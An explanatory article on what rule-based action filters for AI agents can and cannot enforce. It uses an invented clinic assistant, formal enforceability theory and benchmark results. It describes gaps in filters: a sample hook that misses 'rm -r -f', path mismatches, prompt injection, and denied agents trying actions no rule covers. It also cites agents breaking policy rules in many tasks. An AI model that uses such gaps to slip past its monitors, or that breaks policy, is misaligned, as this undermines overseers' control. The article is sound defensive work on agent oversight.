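# What rule-based action filters for AI agents can and cannot catch, with personal data, GDPR, HIPAA and SOC 2 as test cases

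## What an action filter is and what it can see

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that can, for example, send an email, change a database or run a command. An action filter is a program between the model and those tools. It receives each action the model proposes before the action runs, and allows it, blocks it, rewrites it or escalates it to a person. Many filters use fixed rules that people write in advance and ordinary code evaluates, so the same input always gives the same verdict.

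The simpler alternative is to write the rules into the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) tested this on three benchmarks. Agents given the requirements only in their prompt broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. A stronger model helps. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Newer models probably do better still, but a lower violation rate is not enough for a company that must prevent even one leak of a patient database.

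### The agent loop

OpenAI's *function calling* guide divides the agent's work into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, naming a tool and its arguments. The application's own code runs the tool, then sends the result back to the model, and the model either answers in text or requests another call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example of this cycle in which a user asks Claude to fix failing tests. Claude runs the tests, reads two files, makes edits, runs the tests again and only then replies in text. A complex task can chain dozens of calls.

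The model never operates a tool itself. It produces a request, which the filter checks before the application carries it out. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the usual way to connect the filter, a blocking hook, in which the agent framework calls the filter before every tool call and waits for its decision. Because the hook belongs to the framework, the filter still checks the model's requests after a prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the model will read to change what it requests. Cursor, Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI all have such hooks in production.

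### An action record

Take a clinic assistant, invented for illustration, with four tools. `lookup_patient` returns a patient's file, `send_email` writes to any address, `issue_refund` pays money back and `export_records` saves many patients' records to a file. An employer has written to ask why one of its staff misses work on Thursdays, and the assistant proposes to answer. The filter receives this action record, in which every person, address and number is invented:

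```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-06T14:32:07Z",
  "session_id": "s-2207",
  "user": { "id": "u-31", "role": "front_desk" },
  "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "patient_id": "P-1043",
    "to": "hr@northgate.example",
    "subject": "Thursday absences",
    "body": "Dana Reyes will miss Thursdays until March. She needs the day to recover from her infusion."
  },
  "email_on_file": "dana.reyes@mail.example",
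  "earlier_events": [
    { "time": "2026-10-06T14:31:40Z",
      "tool": "lookup_patient",
      "arguments": { "patient_id": "P-1043" },
      "verdict": "allow" }
  ]
}
```

A standard tool-call request contains only part of this information. In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, the request lists the tool's name and its arguments in separate fields, along with the client program's name and version. The clinic's own software has to add the user's role and the patient's address on file.

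| Field | Kind | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| `time`, `session_id`, `user` | structured | the clinic's software |
| `tool` | structured | the model, from four possible names |
| `patient_id`, `to` | structured | the model |
| `subject`, `body` | free text | the model |
| `email_on_file` | structured | the clinic's database |
| `earlier_events` | structured, except for text in old arguments | the filter's log |

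A structured field has a fixed type and meaning, so code can compare its value with another, but the value may still be wrong. The model filled in `patient_id`, and if it put in the wrong patient, the software would fetch the wrong address on file and use it in every comparison. To prevent some of these errors, OpenAI's guide recommends that code pass in any argument the application already knows, instead of letting the model fill it in.

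Some fields have a type but very little structure. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passes a shell command to the filter as a single string, which can contain a whole program. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* includes a sample script that blocks any command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. The command `rm -r -f` does the same thing, but the script doesn't block it. File paths cause a similar problem on Windows, where they arrive with backslashes, so a rule that looks for `/src/` never matches and the call proceeds.

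Other content never reaches the filter. When a Claude Code user mentions a file with the `@` sign, the program by default copies the file into the prompt without a tool call, so no hook for tool calls fires. A filter that runs before a call also doesn't receive the call's result. For `lookup_patient`, it receives the patient number but not the file the call returns. Claude Code has a second hook that runs after the call and can replace the result before the model receives it.

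### A rule and its verdicts

Here is one rule for the invented clinic:

```
RULE outside_recipient
  IF   tool = "send_email"
  AND  arguments.to does not end in "@clinic.example"
  AND  arguments.to is not email_on_file
  THEN escalate to the privacy officer
  ELSE allow
```

The rule escalates this record because all three conditions hold: the tool is `send_email`, the address ends in `@northgate.example`, and it differs from `dana.reyes@mail.example`. The rule never uses the email's body. It would also escalate a note about parking sent to the same address, and it would allow another patient's test results to be sent to Dana Reyes's own address.

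*Allow* lets the call run unchanged. *Block* stops it, and the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. *Sapien* (2026) builds on this behaviour by returning every denial to the agent, which can correct itself, because escalating to the user would shift the burden of enforcement onto a human. The drawback is that the agent may then try something that no rule covers.

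*Rewrite* changes the arguments and lets the changed call run. For example, the clinic's filter could remove the diagnosis column from an `export_records` call. In Claude Code, a hook that rewrites a call must return all the arguments, including the unchanged ones, and the permission rules then apply to the new version.

*Escalate* holds the call until someone else decides. In Claude Code, `ask` prompts the user, while `defer` ends the turn and leaves the call pending until an outside program resumes the session. `defer` works only in non-interactive runs, and only if the model made a single call in that turn. If the model made several calls, Claude Code ignores the `defer` verdict and sends the call through its normal permission flow. The Model Context Protocol draft specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call.

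Filters differ in how many verdicts they can return. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), an open specification for such filters, requires five. *Faramesh* (2026) allows three and excludes anything probabilistic in between, and *Agentao* (2026) also has three.

| | Allow | Block | Rewrite | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hooks (Anthropic) | allow | deny | new arguments, with allow or ask | ask, defer |
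| *AARM* | allow | deny | modify | step-up, defer |
| *Faramesh* | permit | deny | none | defer |
| *Agentao* | allow | deny | none | prompt |

When several rules apply to one call, the filter needs an order of precedence. In Claude Code, the order is deny, defer, ask, then allow, so a hook that allows a call cannot override one that denies it.

### Rules with memory

The rule `outside_recipient` checks one action and ignores `earlier_events`. Rules like this miss many harms that result from several actions together. Suppose the invented clinic caps refunds at $50 per call. Three refunds of $45 to the same patient would all pass, while a rule that applied the cap to the day's total would stop the second. *ToolGuardian* (2026) applies the same idea to data. An agent may read sensitive local files and may use the network, but the filter can block unauthorized network communication after such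 a read.

*Agentao* treats the decision as a function of four inputs, which in simplified notation is:

$$\text{verdict} = D(t, a, s, p)$$

Here t is the tool, a is its arguments, s is the state of the running system, and p is the policy in force. A rule with memory takes the history in s as part of its input. It is still a fixed rule, because the same call after the same history gets the same verdict.

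A filter that uses the history of earlier actions has to store it somewhere. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed protocol-level sessions, and any request can now reach any copy of a server. A filter in front of such a server needs an identifier from elsewhere to tell that an export and an email belong to the same task. This is easier for a filter inside the agent framework. Claude Code, for example, passes a session identifier to its hooks.

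Hong and colleagues found 93 requirements in their three benchmarks that rules could enforce. Only five needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of data, which require the filter to remember earlier calls. All five came from the benchmark for a medical-records assistant. A language model wrote that benchmark's policy for the study, so the count is only weak evidence that a real clinic will need this memory more than an airline's booking desk will.

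### Misses, false blocks and model judges

A filter can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful action that it allows, such as the email with another patient's test results. A false block is a permitted action that it stops. For example, `outside_recipient` would stop a letter to a specialist to whom the clinic has referred the patient. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the filter allows, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that it stops.

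A model judge is a language model or trained classifier that decides, with some rate of error, whether an action breaks a policy. Given the record above, a judge could detect that the email body discloses medical treatment to an employer, which a rule that compares addresses cannot do. Hong and colleagues describe the difference between rules and judges as one between deduction and induction. If the code and the record are correct, a rule's author can prove that, without the privacy officer's consent, no email goes to any outside address except the one on file. The proof covers only the rule's condition, though, and the harm may lie outside it. A judge's reliability can only be estimated from its error rates on samples.

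*AgentTrust* (2026) tested the effect of adding a judge to the rules. The judge reviewed every action that the rules had not already blocked, so it could add blocks but not remove any. On a benchmark of 630 independent scenarios, misses fell from 6.4% to 0.3% and false blocks rose from 2.1% to 4.8%. On the project's internal benchmark, misses fell from 5.4% to 0.8% and false blocks rose from 2.3% to 9.0%.

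To see the workload behind these percentages, suppose the invented assistant makes 1,000 calls a day, ten of them harmful. At the rates from the 630 scenarios, the rules alone would stop about 21 permitted calls a day and let through about 19 harmful ones a month. With the judge added, about 48 permitted calls would be stopped a day and about one harmful call would get through a month. Whether the judge is worth adding depends on how much damage a harmful call does and who has to deal with the permitted calls that get stopped.

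Rules also do worse on cases their writers did not anticipate. A different paper also called *AgentTrust* (2026), subtitled *A Self-Improving Trust Layer for AI-Agent Actions*, tested hand-written rules on a realistic set of unfamiliar cases. The rules reached 48% accuracy, while a strong general-purpose model used as a judge reached roughly 84% to 85% with almost no false blocks. This is serious evidence against relying on rules alone, at least where the actions are varied and hard to list in advance.

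Not every model works well as a judge. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier that Meta built to detect unsafe content. It caught 85% of a curated set of violations, with 9% false blocks. On the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, it caught 54%, with 10% false blocks. Its training on harmful text carried over only partly to harmful tool calls.

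Some designs combine the two methods. *ActGov* (2026) uses a language model only to fill in certain fields of the record, such as where an argument came from, and leaves the verdict to rules. In *Sapien*, a language model writes the policy once per task, before the agent starts work. Both designs confine the model's errors to one part of the system but do not remove them. An exact rule still gives a wrong verdict when a field is wrong. Because such errors remain, Hong and colleagues classify guardrails with model-generated rules as probabilistic.

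### Personal data and the three regimes

Personal data is a hard test for a filter because it appears in both structured fields and free text. In European law, the term means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. PII, personally identifiable information, is the term used in American practice and by most detection tools, and it usually means a list of identifier types such as names, email addresses and card numbers. PHI, protected health information, is the individually identifiable health information that American health-privacy rules cover. In the clinic's email, a PII detection tool would mark the name Dana Reyes but probably miss the word "infusion", the part she would least want her employer to read.

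The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a European Union law that has applied directly in every member state since May 2018. It binds organisations that decide why and how to process personal data and those that process it on their behalf. This includes organisations outside the Union that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

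The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is a 1996 US federal law, but most of the duties relevant to a filter are in regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services issued under it. These regulations bind health plans, healthcare clearinghouses, providers that bill electronically, and the contractors that handle protected health information (PHI) for them. The department's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rules, and state attorneys general can also sue.

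SOC 2 is a type of report in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, measured against criteria that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes. No law requires a company to have one and no regulator enforces it, but business customers often make it a condition of a contract.

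## Deciding whether a rule can settle a given harm

Before anyone writes a rule for the clinic's email to the employer, or for a duty under the GDPR or HIPAA, it is worth finding out whether a rule can prevent the harm at all. Five questions, asked in order, decide this:

1. Is the deciding fact in the action record?
2. Can code compute the condition exactly?
3. Is every violation visible at some finite point?
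4. Does the violation show in a single run, without comparing it with other runs?
5. Can the filter stop the act before it takes effect?

A run is the full sequence of actions an agent takes from start to finish. If all five answers are yes, a correctly written fixed rule can prevent the harm. If any answer is no, a rule can at best prevent something close to the harm, and the question that got the no shows where to look for a substitute.

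The theory behind these questions is older than language-model agents. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies one program can enforce on another by monitoring its steps and halting it just before a forbidden one. Firewalls, operating-system access checks and action filters that block calls all work this way.

### Is the deciding fact in the action record?

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) distinguishes two reasons a filter can fail. The filter may be unable to observe the events that matter, or it may observe them but be unable to compute the right verdict. In the first case, a more sophisticated filter with the same input also fails.

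Suppose a receptionist asks the clinic's AI assistant to open her neighbour's file out of curiosity. The filter receives a user, a role, the tool `lookup_patient` and a patient number. It would receive the same values if she were booking the neighbour's next appointment. The two calls differ only in her reason, which no field records. Replacing the rule with a model judge doesn't help here, because the judge would also have to guess.

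Adding a field might help a rule catch staff who open patient files out of curiosity. The clinic's software could attach the date of the patient's next appointment, and a rule could let front-desk staff open only the files of patients due within a week. That rule is exact, but it checks only the appointment date, so it can't determine why someone is opening the file. It lets the receptionist read the file of a neighbour who is due tomorrow, and it blocks the lookup when a former patient calls about an old bill.

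A monitor can also miss whole actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, give the example of an application with direct access to a hardware device, where the monitor cannot intercept what passes between the two. Schneider discusses a rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file. It works only if the rule's author has found every way to send a message, including the obscure ones. At the clinic, `export_records` might save to a folder that an outside billing firm can open. The export then sends data to that firm, and a rule that lists only `send_email` misses it.

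### Can code compute the condition exactly?

The check has to end and return yes or no for any finite sequence of actions. Hamlen and colleagues explicitly require this. Comparing an amount with a cap or an address with a list easily meets the requirement, but some conditions cannot. For example, no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever take a certain forbidden step. A program that could do this would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible because no program can determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

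No rule can predict in every case whether a program run by an agent's shell command will overwrite a patient file. Hamlen and colleagues give the similar example of a policy that no program may write to the first 512 cells of a disk. Nobody can determine in advance, for every program, whether it will comply, but a monitor that intercepts each write only has to check the cell number. For the same reason, the clinic would do better to check file operations in the operating system than to search command strings for dangerous words.

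Other conditions fail because nobody can write a definition of them that code can compute. One example is whether the clinic's email discloses medical treatment. The email's text is in the record, and a rule could search it for medical words such as "infusion", but that search would miss "Dana is with us every Thursday until March", which discloses just as much if it comes from a cancer clinic.

A common substitute is a stricter condition that code can compute. Schneider points out that a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one, but may stop runs that comply with the original. In the extreme case, the stricter policy forbids everything. The clinic's rule `outside_recipient` is milder. It stops the email about the infusion by holding back all email to unfamiliar outside addresses. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harmless email the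 clinic sends to such addresses.

Exact rules can still be hard to check as a set. Someone writing rules may want a tool that reports whether a set of them can ever block anything, since a rule that never fires is probably a mistake. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that no such tool can work for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. The analysis becomes possible again, though sometimes slow, if counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and a few further restrictions hold. Spending caps and rate limits fit that form, so there is little reason to write them any other way.

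### Is every violation visible at some finite point?

A safety property is a requirement whose every violation is already visible at some finite point in the sequence of actions. In symbols, let P be the set of permitted runs, treated as infinite sequences, and let $x_{\le n}$ be the first n actions of a run x. Then P is a safety property if

$$\forall x \notin P \;\; \exists n \;\; \forall y: \; x_{\le n}\,y \notin P$$

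In other words, every forbidden run has a beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation y can put right. Emailing test results to the wrong person is a bad prefix because the assistant can't unsend the email.

Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A monitor's decisions can depend only on the steps taken so far. It cannot allow a bad beginning that later steps might correct, because the run might end before they happen. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

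Rules with memory fit this definition. The rule against sending after reading a file needs only two states. The program may do anything until it first reads a file, and anything except send after that. Schneider expected real security policies to need only modest memory. The clinic's refund cap supports that, since it needs one running total per patient per day.

Suppose a rule requires that every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation email. No finite wait can prove a violation, because even after a year the email may still come. Schneider gives two similar examples, a guarantee that a customer who has paid will get the service and a guarantee that nobody is denied a resource forever.

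A deadline turns this kind of requirement into a safety property, because once someone has waited past the limit, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The clinic should therefore replace "eventually" or "in due course" in its policy with "within one day". That makes a violation detectable, although the filter may still be unable to prevent it.

### Does the violation show in a single run?

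A stranger emails the clinic to ask when Dana Reyes has her next appointment, and the assistant replies that it cannot discuss appointments. Whether this reply reveals that she is a patient depends on what the assistant would have written if she were not. If it gives the same refusal no matter whom the question is about, the stranger learns nothing. If it tells people who ask about non-patients that the clinic has no such patient, the refusal reveals that she is one. The filter receives only the refusal, which has the same text in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart.

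So "reveals nothing about X" is a property of a system's whole set of runs, not of any single run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) makes this difference precise by treating a system T as the set of all its possible runs. An ordinary property P is a set of permitted runs, and the system satisfies it if every one of its runs is in that set, or $T \subseteq P$. A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted systems, and the system satisfies it if $T \in H$. We can test an ordinary property one run at a time, but testing a hyperproperty generally requires considering the runs together.

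One of their examples, observational determinism, fits the stranger's email:

$$\forall t, t' \in T: \; t[0] =_L t'[0] \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx_L t'$$

Here t and t′ are any two runs, t[0] and t′[0] are their starting states, and the subscript L limits a comparison to what an outsider can observe. If two runs look the same to the outsider at the start, they must keep looking the same. At the clinic, one run has Dana Reyes in the patient database and the other does not, and the stranger must not be able to tell which is real. Two short replies are enough to show a violation, so it appears after a finite number of steps, but only someone who has both replies can see it.

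A log that covers every session records them as one long run, which is enough to calculate the average time patients have waited for a reply. It does not allow a comparison with a run in which Dana Reyes is not a patient, because that run never happened.

Blocking can even create a leak. Removing runs from a system never breaks a safety property, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can break a hyperproperty. Their example is a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so both values are possible whatever the secret is. Removing every run except those that output the secret makes the system reveal it each time. A clinic rule that blocked all replies about patients and no others would have a similar effect, because a stranger asking about someone would get no answer exactly when that person was a patient.

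Keeping the secret away from the model is the better approach. Hamlen and colleagues describe administrators who want untrusted programs to behave exactly as if a file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to decide whether a program behaves the same with and without the file. But the administrators can rewrite the program so that every directory listing omits the file, without having to decide whether the original program would have broken the policy. Likewise, the clinic could answer strangers with an assistant that has no access to `lookup_patient`. Where the assistant does need the data, data labels can apply the same idea.

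Comparison is also possible before deployment. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) uses self-composition, which combines copies of a system into one derived system. For many hyperproperties, checking whether the original system satisfies them then reduces to checking an ordinary property of the derived system. This method can verify a design, but a filter cannot apply it to a single live call.

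### Can the filter stop the act before it takes effect?

A filter still cannot enforce some safety properties, because it can detect a violation but cannot prevent it. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody may wait for a resource for more than a set number of seconds. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds this into the theory by separating actions that a mechanism can control from actions that it can only observe.

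Prohibitions and duties differ in the same way. A filter can prevent the breach of a prohibition by blocking the act, but a duty is breached by failing to act, which leaves nothing to block. Suppose the clinic promises to answer every request for records within ten days. Its software can log the request, look for a reply and alert someone on day eight, but a filter that only blocks cannot produce the reply. A filter that runs only when the model proposes a call may not raise the alert either, because an assistant that has dropped the request may propose nothing, so a scheduled job has to check for missing replies.

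Duties without a deadline are harder still. *What Can Be Enforced?* includes a proof that no filter can be both sound and transparent when a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Ligatti and colleagues require both properties of a good monitor. A sound monitor lets through only what obeys the policy, and a transparent one preserves runs that already obey it. The filter has to decide as soon as the agent proposes a payment. If it blocks the payment, it is not transparent, because the agent might have gone on to confirm. If it allows the payment, it is not sound, because the agent might never confirm and the money has gone.

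A monitor with more powers can enforce more rules. Ligatti and colleagues describe four kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions, and an edit automaton can do all of these. An edit automaton could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives and then release both.

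This works only if the payment can wait. Ligatti and colleagues note that a delay usually changes the behaviour of an interactive program that needs the result of one action before it takes the next. An AI agent usually works this way, since the model receives the result of the refund before it writes the email. If a monitor must forward each valid action before considering the next, and the program may propose actions in any order, the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can drop and add actions.

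Two design changes avoid much of the problem. The clinic can make `issue_refund` itself send a standard confirmation. It can also turn the duty into a prohibition, with the filter blocking every call after a refund except the confirmation email. Schneider gives a similar rule for a seller, who may do nothing after taking payment except serve the customer. Under such rules, the seller or agent can still stop work altogether but can't move on to other business.

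### A theorem and three policies

Theorem 1 of *What Can Be Enforced?* combines several of these conditions for filters that decide on each action before it takes effect. In simplified notation:

$$P \text{ is enforceable} \iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \in \mathsf{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$$

P is a policy that permits at least one run. It is enforceable if some filter of the type described below is both sound and transparent. Good(P) is the set of finite action sequences that contain no bad prefix. RA stands for register automata, which are simple machines with finitely many states, a few stored values and a set of counters, such as one counter per recipient. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tests the machine may apply to the data, such as whether two values are equal or a total is under a cap. Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts from outside, which the theorem assumes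 are always correct. The theorem applies to filters that are register automata, which covers many practical rule languages.

One half of the proof constructs the filter, which runs the machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would take the machine into a bad state. This filter prevents every bad prefix and never blocks an action in a run that obeys the policy.

The other half starts with a sound and transparent filter. If the policy were not a safety property, there would be a forbidden run x with no bad prefix, so each of its beginnings could still continue into a permitted run. When the actions of x are proposed one at a time, the history and the proposal at every step are the same as in some permitted run, so a transparent filter must allow the action. The filter would then allow all of x, which contradicts its soundness, so the policy must be a safety property. The filter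 also provides the machine that recognises Good(P). The machine runs the filter on a finite sequence and rejects the sequence as soon as the filter does anything other than allow.

Letting a filter rewrite calls or choose at random does not expand the set of policies it can enforce. Escalation to a person fits the theorem only if that person always returns a safe action. The paper makes no claim about people who make mistakes, so the theorem gives no guarantee if a privacy officer approves the wrong email.

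The paper applies its theory to an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three policies. One caps the total transferred to any recipient in a day. The machine keeps a counter for each pair of recipient k and day w, and it blocks a transfer of amount v if

$$\mathrm{spent}_{k,w} + v > c$$

where c is the cap. With a cap of $100, transfers of $60 and $30 pass and bring the counter to $90. Another $20 would make $110, so the filter blocks it, and the counter stays at $90 because the blocked transfer had no effect. The next day has a counter of its own, so nothing needs resetting. A trusted clock has to supply the day, since a model that could fill in the date could also give itself a fresh allowance. The filter must also reject negative amounts, or a transfer of −$50 would make room for more spending.

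Another policy forbids the assistant to send anything after the user revokes its access. The filter needs a single flag to enforce this. Once the revocation sets the flag, the filter blocks every send. The rule is exact as long as the revocation reaches the filter as an event and the rule covers every tool that can send.

The remaining policy forbids sending an email whose body contains PII to anyone not on an approved list. It has the right form for a rule because a violation is final once the email is sent. Checking the recipient against the list is also easy. If an outside source could always correctly determine whether a body contains PII, its answer would be part of Π and the theorem would apply.

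No such source exists. Code can search for nine digits in the format of a US social security number, so a policy against that format would be enforceable. But PII also includes names, which have no fixed format, and some names, such as "Grace" and "Will", are also ordinary words. "The mayor's wife" contains no name but still identifies someone. Deciding such cases requires understanding the sentence and knowing something about the people in it. A model judge can only estimate the answer, so the theorem's guarantee no longer covers the policy as written.

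### Ten harms at the clinic

The table applies the five questions to ten harms that the invented clinic assistant could cause. It assumes that the filter has a trusted clock and a log of earlier events, including any withdrawal of consent.

| Harm | First question it fails | Reason | What the clinic can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A front-desk user exports many patients' records | None | The role and the tool are structured fields | Block `export_records` for that role |
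| Refunds to one patient exceed the daily cap | None | The log holds the earlier amounts | Add up the day's refunds and block the one that exceeds the cap |
| The assistant emails a patient who has withdrawn consent to email | None | The log holds the withdrawal | Set a flag and block later emails to that patient |
| A receptionist opens a neighbour's file out of curiosity | Fact in the record | No field holds her reason | Require an upcoming appointment, and review other lookups |
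| The model fills in the wrong patient number, and test results go to the wrong person | Fact in the record | No field holds the patient the user meant | Have the application supply the patient number |
| An email tells an employer about a patient's treatment | Exact computation | Disclosure depends on what the text means | Escalate all email to unfamiliar outside addresses |
| An email promises a refund that nobody approved | Exact computation | A promise can take any wording | Allow only fixed templates for emails about refunds |
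| A patient never gets confirmation of a refund | Finite point | The email may still come | Have `issue_refund` send the confirmation |
| Replies let strangers work out who is a patient | Single run | The leak depends on what the assistant would write about non-patients | Answer strangers without access to patient data |
| A request for records goes unanswered for more than ten days | Stopping the act | Blocking cannot produce a reply | Run a scheduled check that alerts staff on day eight |

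## Writing rules for harms that show in structured fields

Someone still has to write a rule for each harm that passes all five questions. Hong and colleagues sorted the requirements in agent benchmarks by the kind of rule that could enforce them. The seven kinds below cover nearly all the requirements that rules can enforce. The main exception is information-flow control, which tracks data from its source to wherever it ends up.

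### Seven kinds of rule

An argument check compares an argument with a fixed value or list. The invented clinic wants exports to go only to two folders that outside firms cannot open:

```
RULE export_folder
  IF   tool = "export_records"
  AND  arguments.folder is not "/clinic/reports" or "/clinic/audit"
  THEN block
```

The rule compares the whole path. If it only required the path to begin with `/clinic/reports`, it would also allow `/clinic/reports/../shared`, which leads to a different folder.

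A schema constraint fixes the form of a call. This one, for `issue_refund`, uses JSON Schema, a common format for describing data:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "patient_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^P-[0-9]{4}$" },
    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
  },
  "required": ["patient_id", "amount_cents"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema rejects a refund of "about forty dollars", a refund with no patient and a refund of −$50. Its last line rejects any argument the schema does not list. Schema constraints should run first, so that the other rules can rely on every required field being present and having the right type.

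An ownership check compares the person asking with the owner of the thing they are asking about. Suppose the clinic opens its assistant to patients, who log in with their own accounts:

```
RULE own_file
  IF   tool = "lookup_patient"
  AND  user.role = "patient"
  AND  user.patient_id is not arguments.patient_id
  THEN block
```

Here `user.patient_id` comes from the login, so the model cannot change it. Hong and colleagues added a similar check to an airline tool that cancels tickets, but their version takes the user's number from the model as an extra argument. If the model filled in the ticket owner's number, the call would pass the check no matter who was asking.

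Caps limit a total, such as the clinic's refunds per patient per day. Rate limits restrict how often something happens:

```
RULE lookup_rate
  IF   tool = "lookup_patient"
  AND  this call would be the user's 21st different patient in 60 minutes
  THEN escalate to the privacy officer
```

The clinic should count per user, because a count per session would start again with every new chat. It should also count back 60 minutes from each call. If the counter reset on the hour, someone could open 20 files at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00.

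A required-order rule blocks one call until another has succeeded. Suppose the assistant also answers the phone, and a new tool, `verify_identity`, checks a caller's date of birth and postcode:

```
RULE verify_first
  IF   tool = "lookup_patient"
  AND  user.role = "caller"
  AND  earlier_events has no successful verify_identity
       for arguments.patient_id
  THEN block
```

The verification has to be for the same patient. Otherwise a caller could verify his own identity and then ask about his wife. The log must also record whether the verification succeeded, so the filter needs a hook that runs after the tool call as well as one that runs before it.

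With a fixed confirmation, code asks the user to approve an action and records the answer. If the model asked instead, it might describe a refund wrongly or treat "OK, but what about my other bill?" as a yes.

```
RULE confirm_refund
  IF   tool = "issue_refund"
  AND  no unused approval matches patient_id and amount_cents
  THEN hold the call and show the approval screen
```

The screen takes the patient and the amount from the call's own arguments. An approval for $45 does not cover a refund of $450, and each approval covers only one attempt.

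Fixed response text replaces the model's wording with a template:

```
AFTER issue_refund succeeds
  SHOW "We refunded {amount} to the card ending in {last_four}."
```

Code fills in both values from the payment system's reply, so the message cannot report a failed refund as successful. This only helps if the model cannot add its own message about the refund.

### AgentSpec and Cedar

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for agent rules. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and an enforcement. A rule for large refunds looks roughly like this:

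```
rule @large_refund
trigger
  issue_refund
check
  refund_over_50
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The condition `refund_over_50` is a short function that the rule's author writes separately in ordinary code, and `user_inspection` requires the user to approve the call. *AgentSpec* also offers an enforcement option in which the model re-examines its own action. A rule that uses this option has an exact trigger, but a model decides the outcome.

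Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, was designed for access control in ordinary software. Two of the clinic's rules could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is Staff,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Patient
) when { context.amount_cents <= 5000 };

forbid (
  principal is PortalUser,
  action == Action::"lookup_patient",
  resource
) unless { principal.patient == resource };
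```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and `context` holds the other facts the application supplies with the request. Cedar denies any request that no `permit` covers, and a single matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`.

Cedar stores nothing between requests and returns only allow or deny. To enforce a daily refund cap, the clinic's software would have to add up the day's refunds and put the total in `context`. It would also need its own code to escalate or rewrite a call. In exchange, the language is simple enough for a program to analyse a set of policies and report those that conflict or can never apply.

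### Compiling a written policy into rules

Most companies with a policy have it in prose, and translating it into rules by hand takes an engineer's time. A language model can do the translation, but its rules may be incomplete. On robot-like agents, *AgentSpec*'s model-written rules had a precision of about 96% and a recall of about 71%, so they missed nearly three in ten of the cases they should have caught.

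Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that checks such rules before anyone uses them. It works in four steps:

1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a fixed list that people wrote. It does this five times, and a later vote keeps only the rules that most of the runs produced.
3. Code checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
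4. Code writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

The third step matters because a rule can match the policy sentence it came from and still be unusable. The shop policy in τ²-Bench requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. Under that rule, the agent could never have authenticated a customer, so every tool would have stayed blocked. The compiler found the problem by listing which tools can satisfy each condition, and it removed the two lookup tools from the rule.

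Other faulty rules required confirmation even for a lookup, or read an argument that the tool does not have. In all, 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 proposed shop rules had such structural defects. When Yu and colleagues switched off every check in a separate test, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work. But the checks mostly examine one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other's tools.

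A rule can also run correctly as code but reverse the policy. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. To catch errors like this, the compiler replays its rules on recordings of the agent working without them. This rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The compiler flags a rule if it refuses at least 90% of the calls to any one tool in those runs.

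Yu and colleagues measured the results with a separate set of hand-written rules. Among calls that change data, the share breaking the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent. The airline agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. Its task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, while the shop agent's fell from 52.4% to 50.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant on a single attempt per task.

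The violation rates without rules depend on how strictly one reads the policy. If one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, they drop to 36.8% and 13.6%. The improvement is then smaller, though still large.

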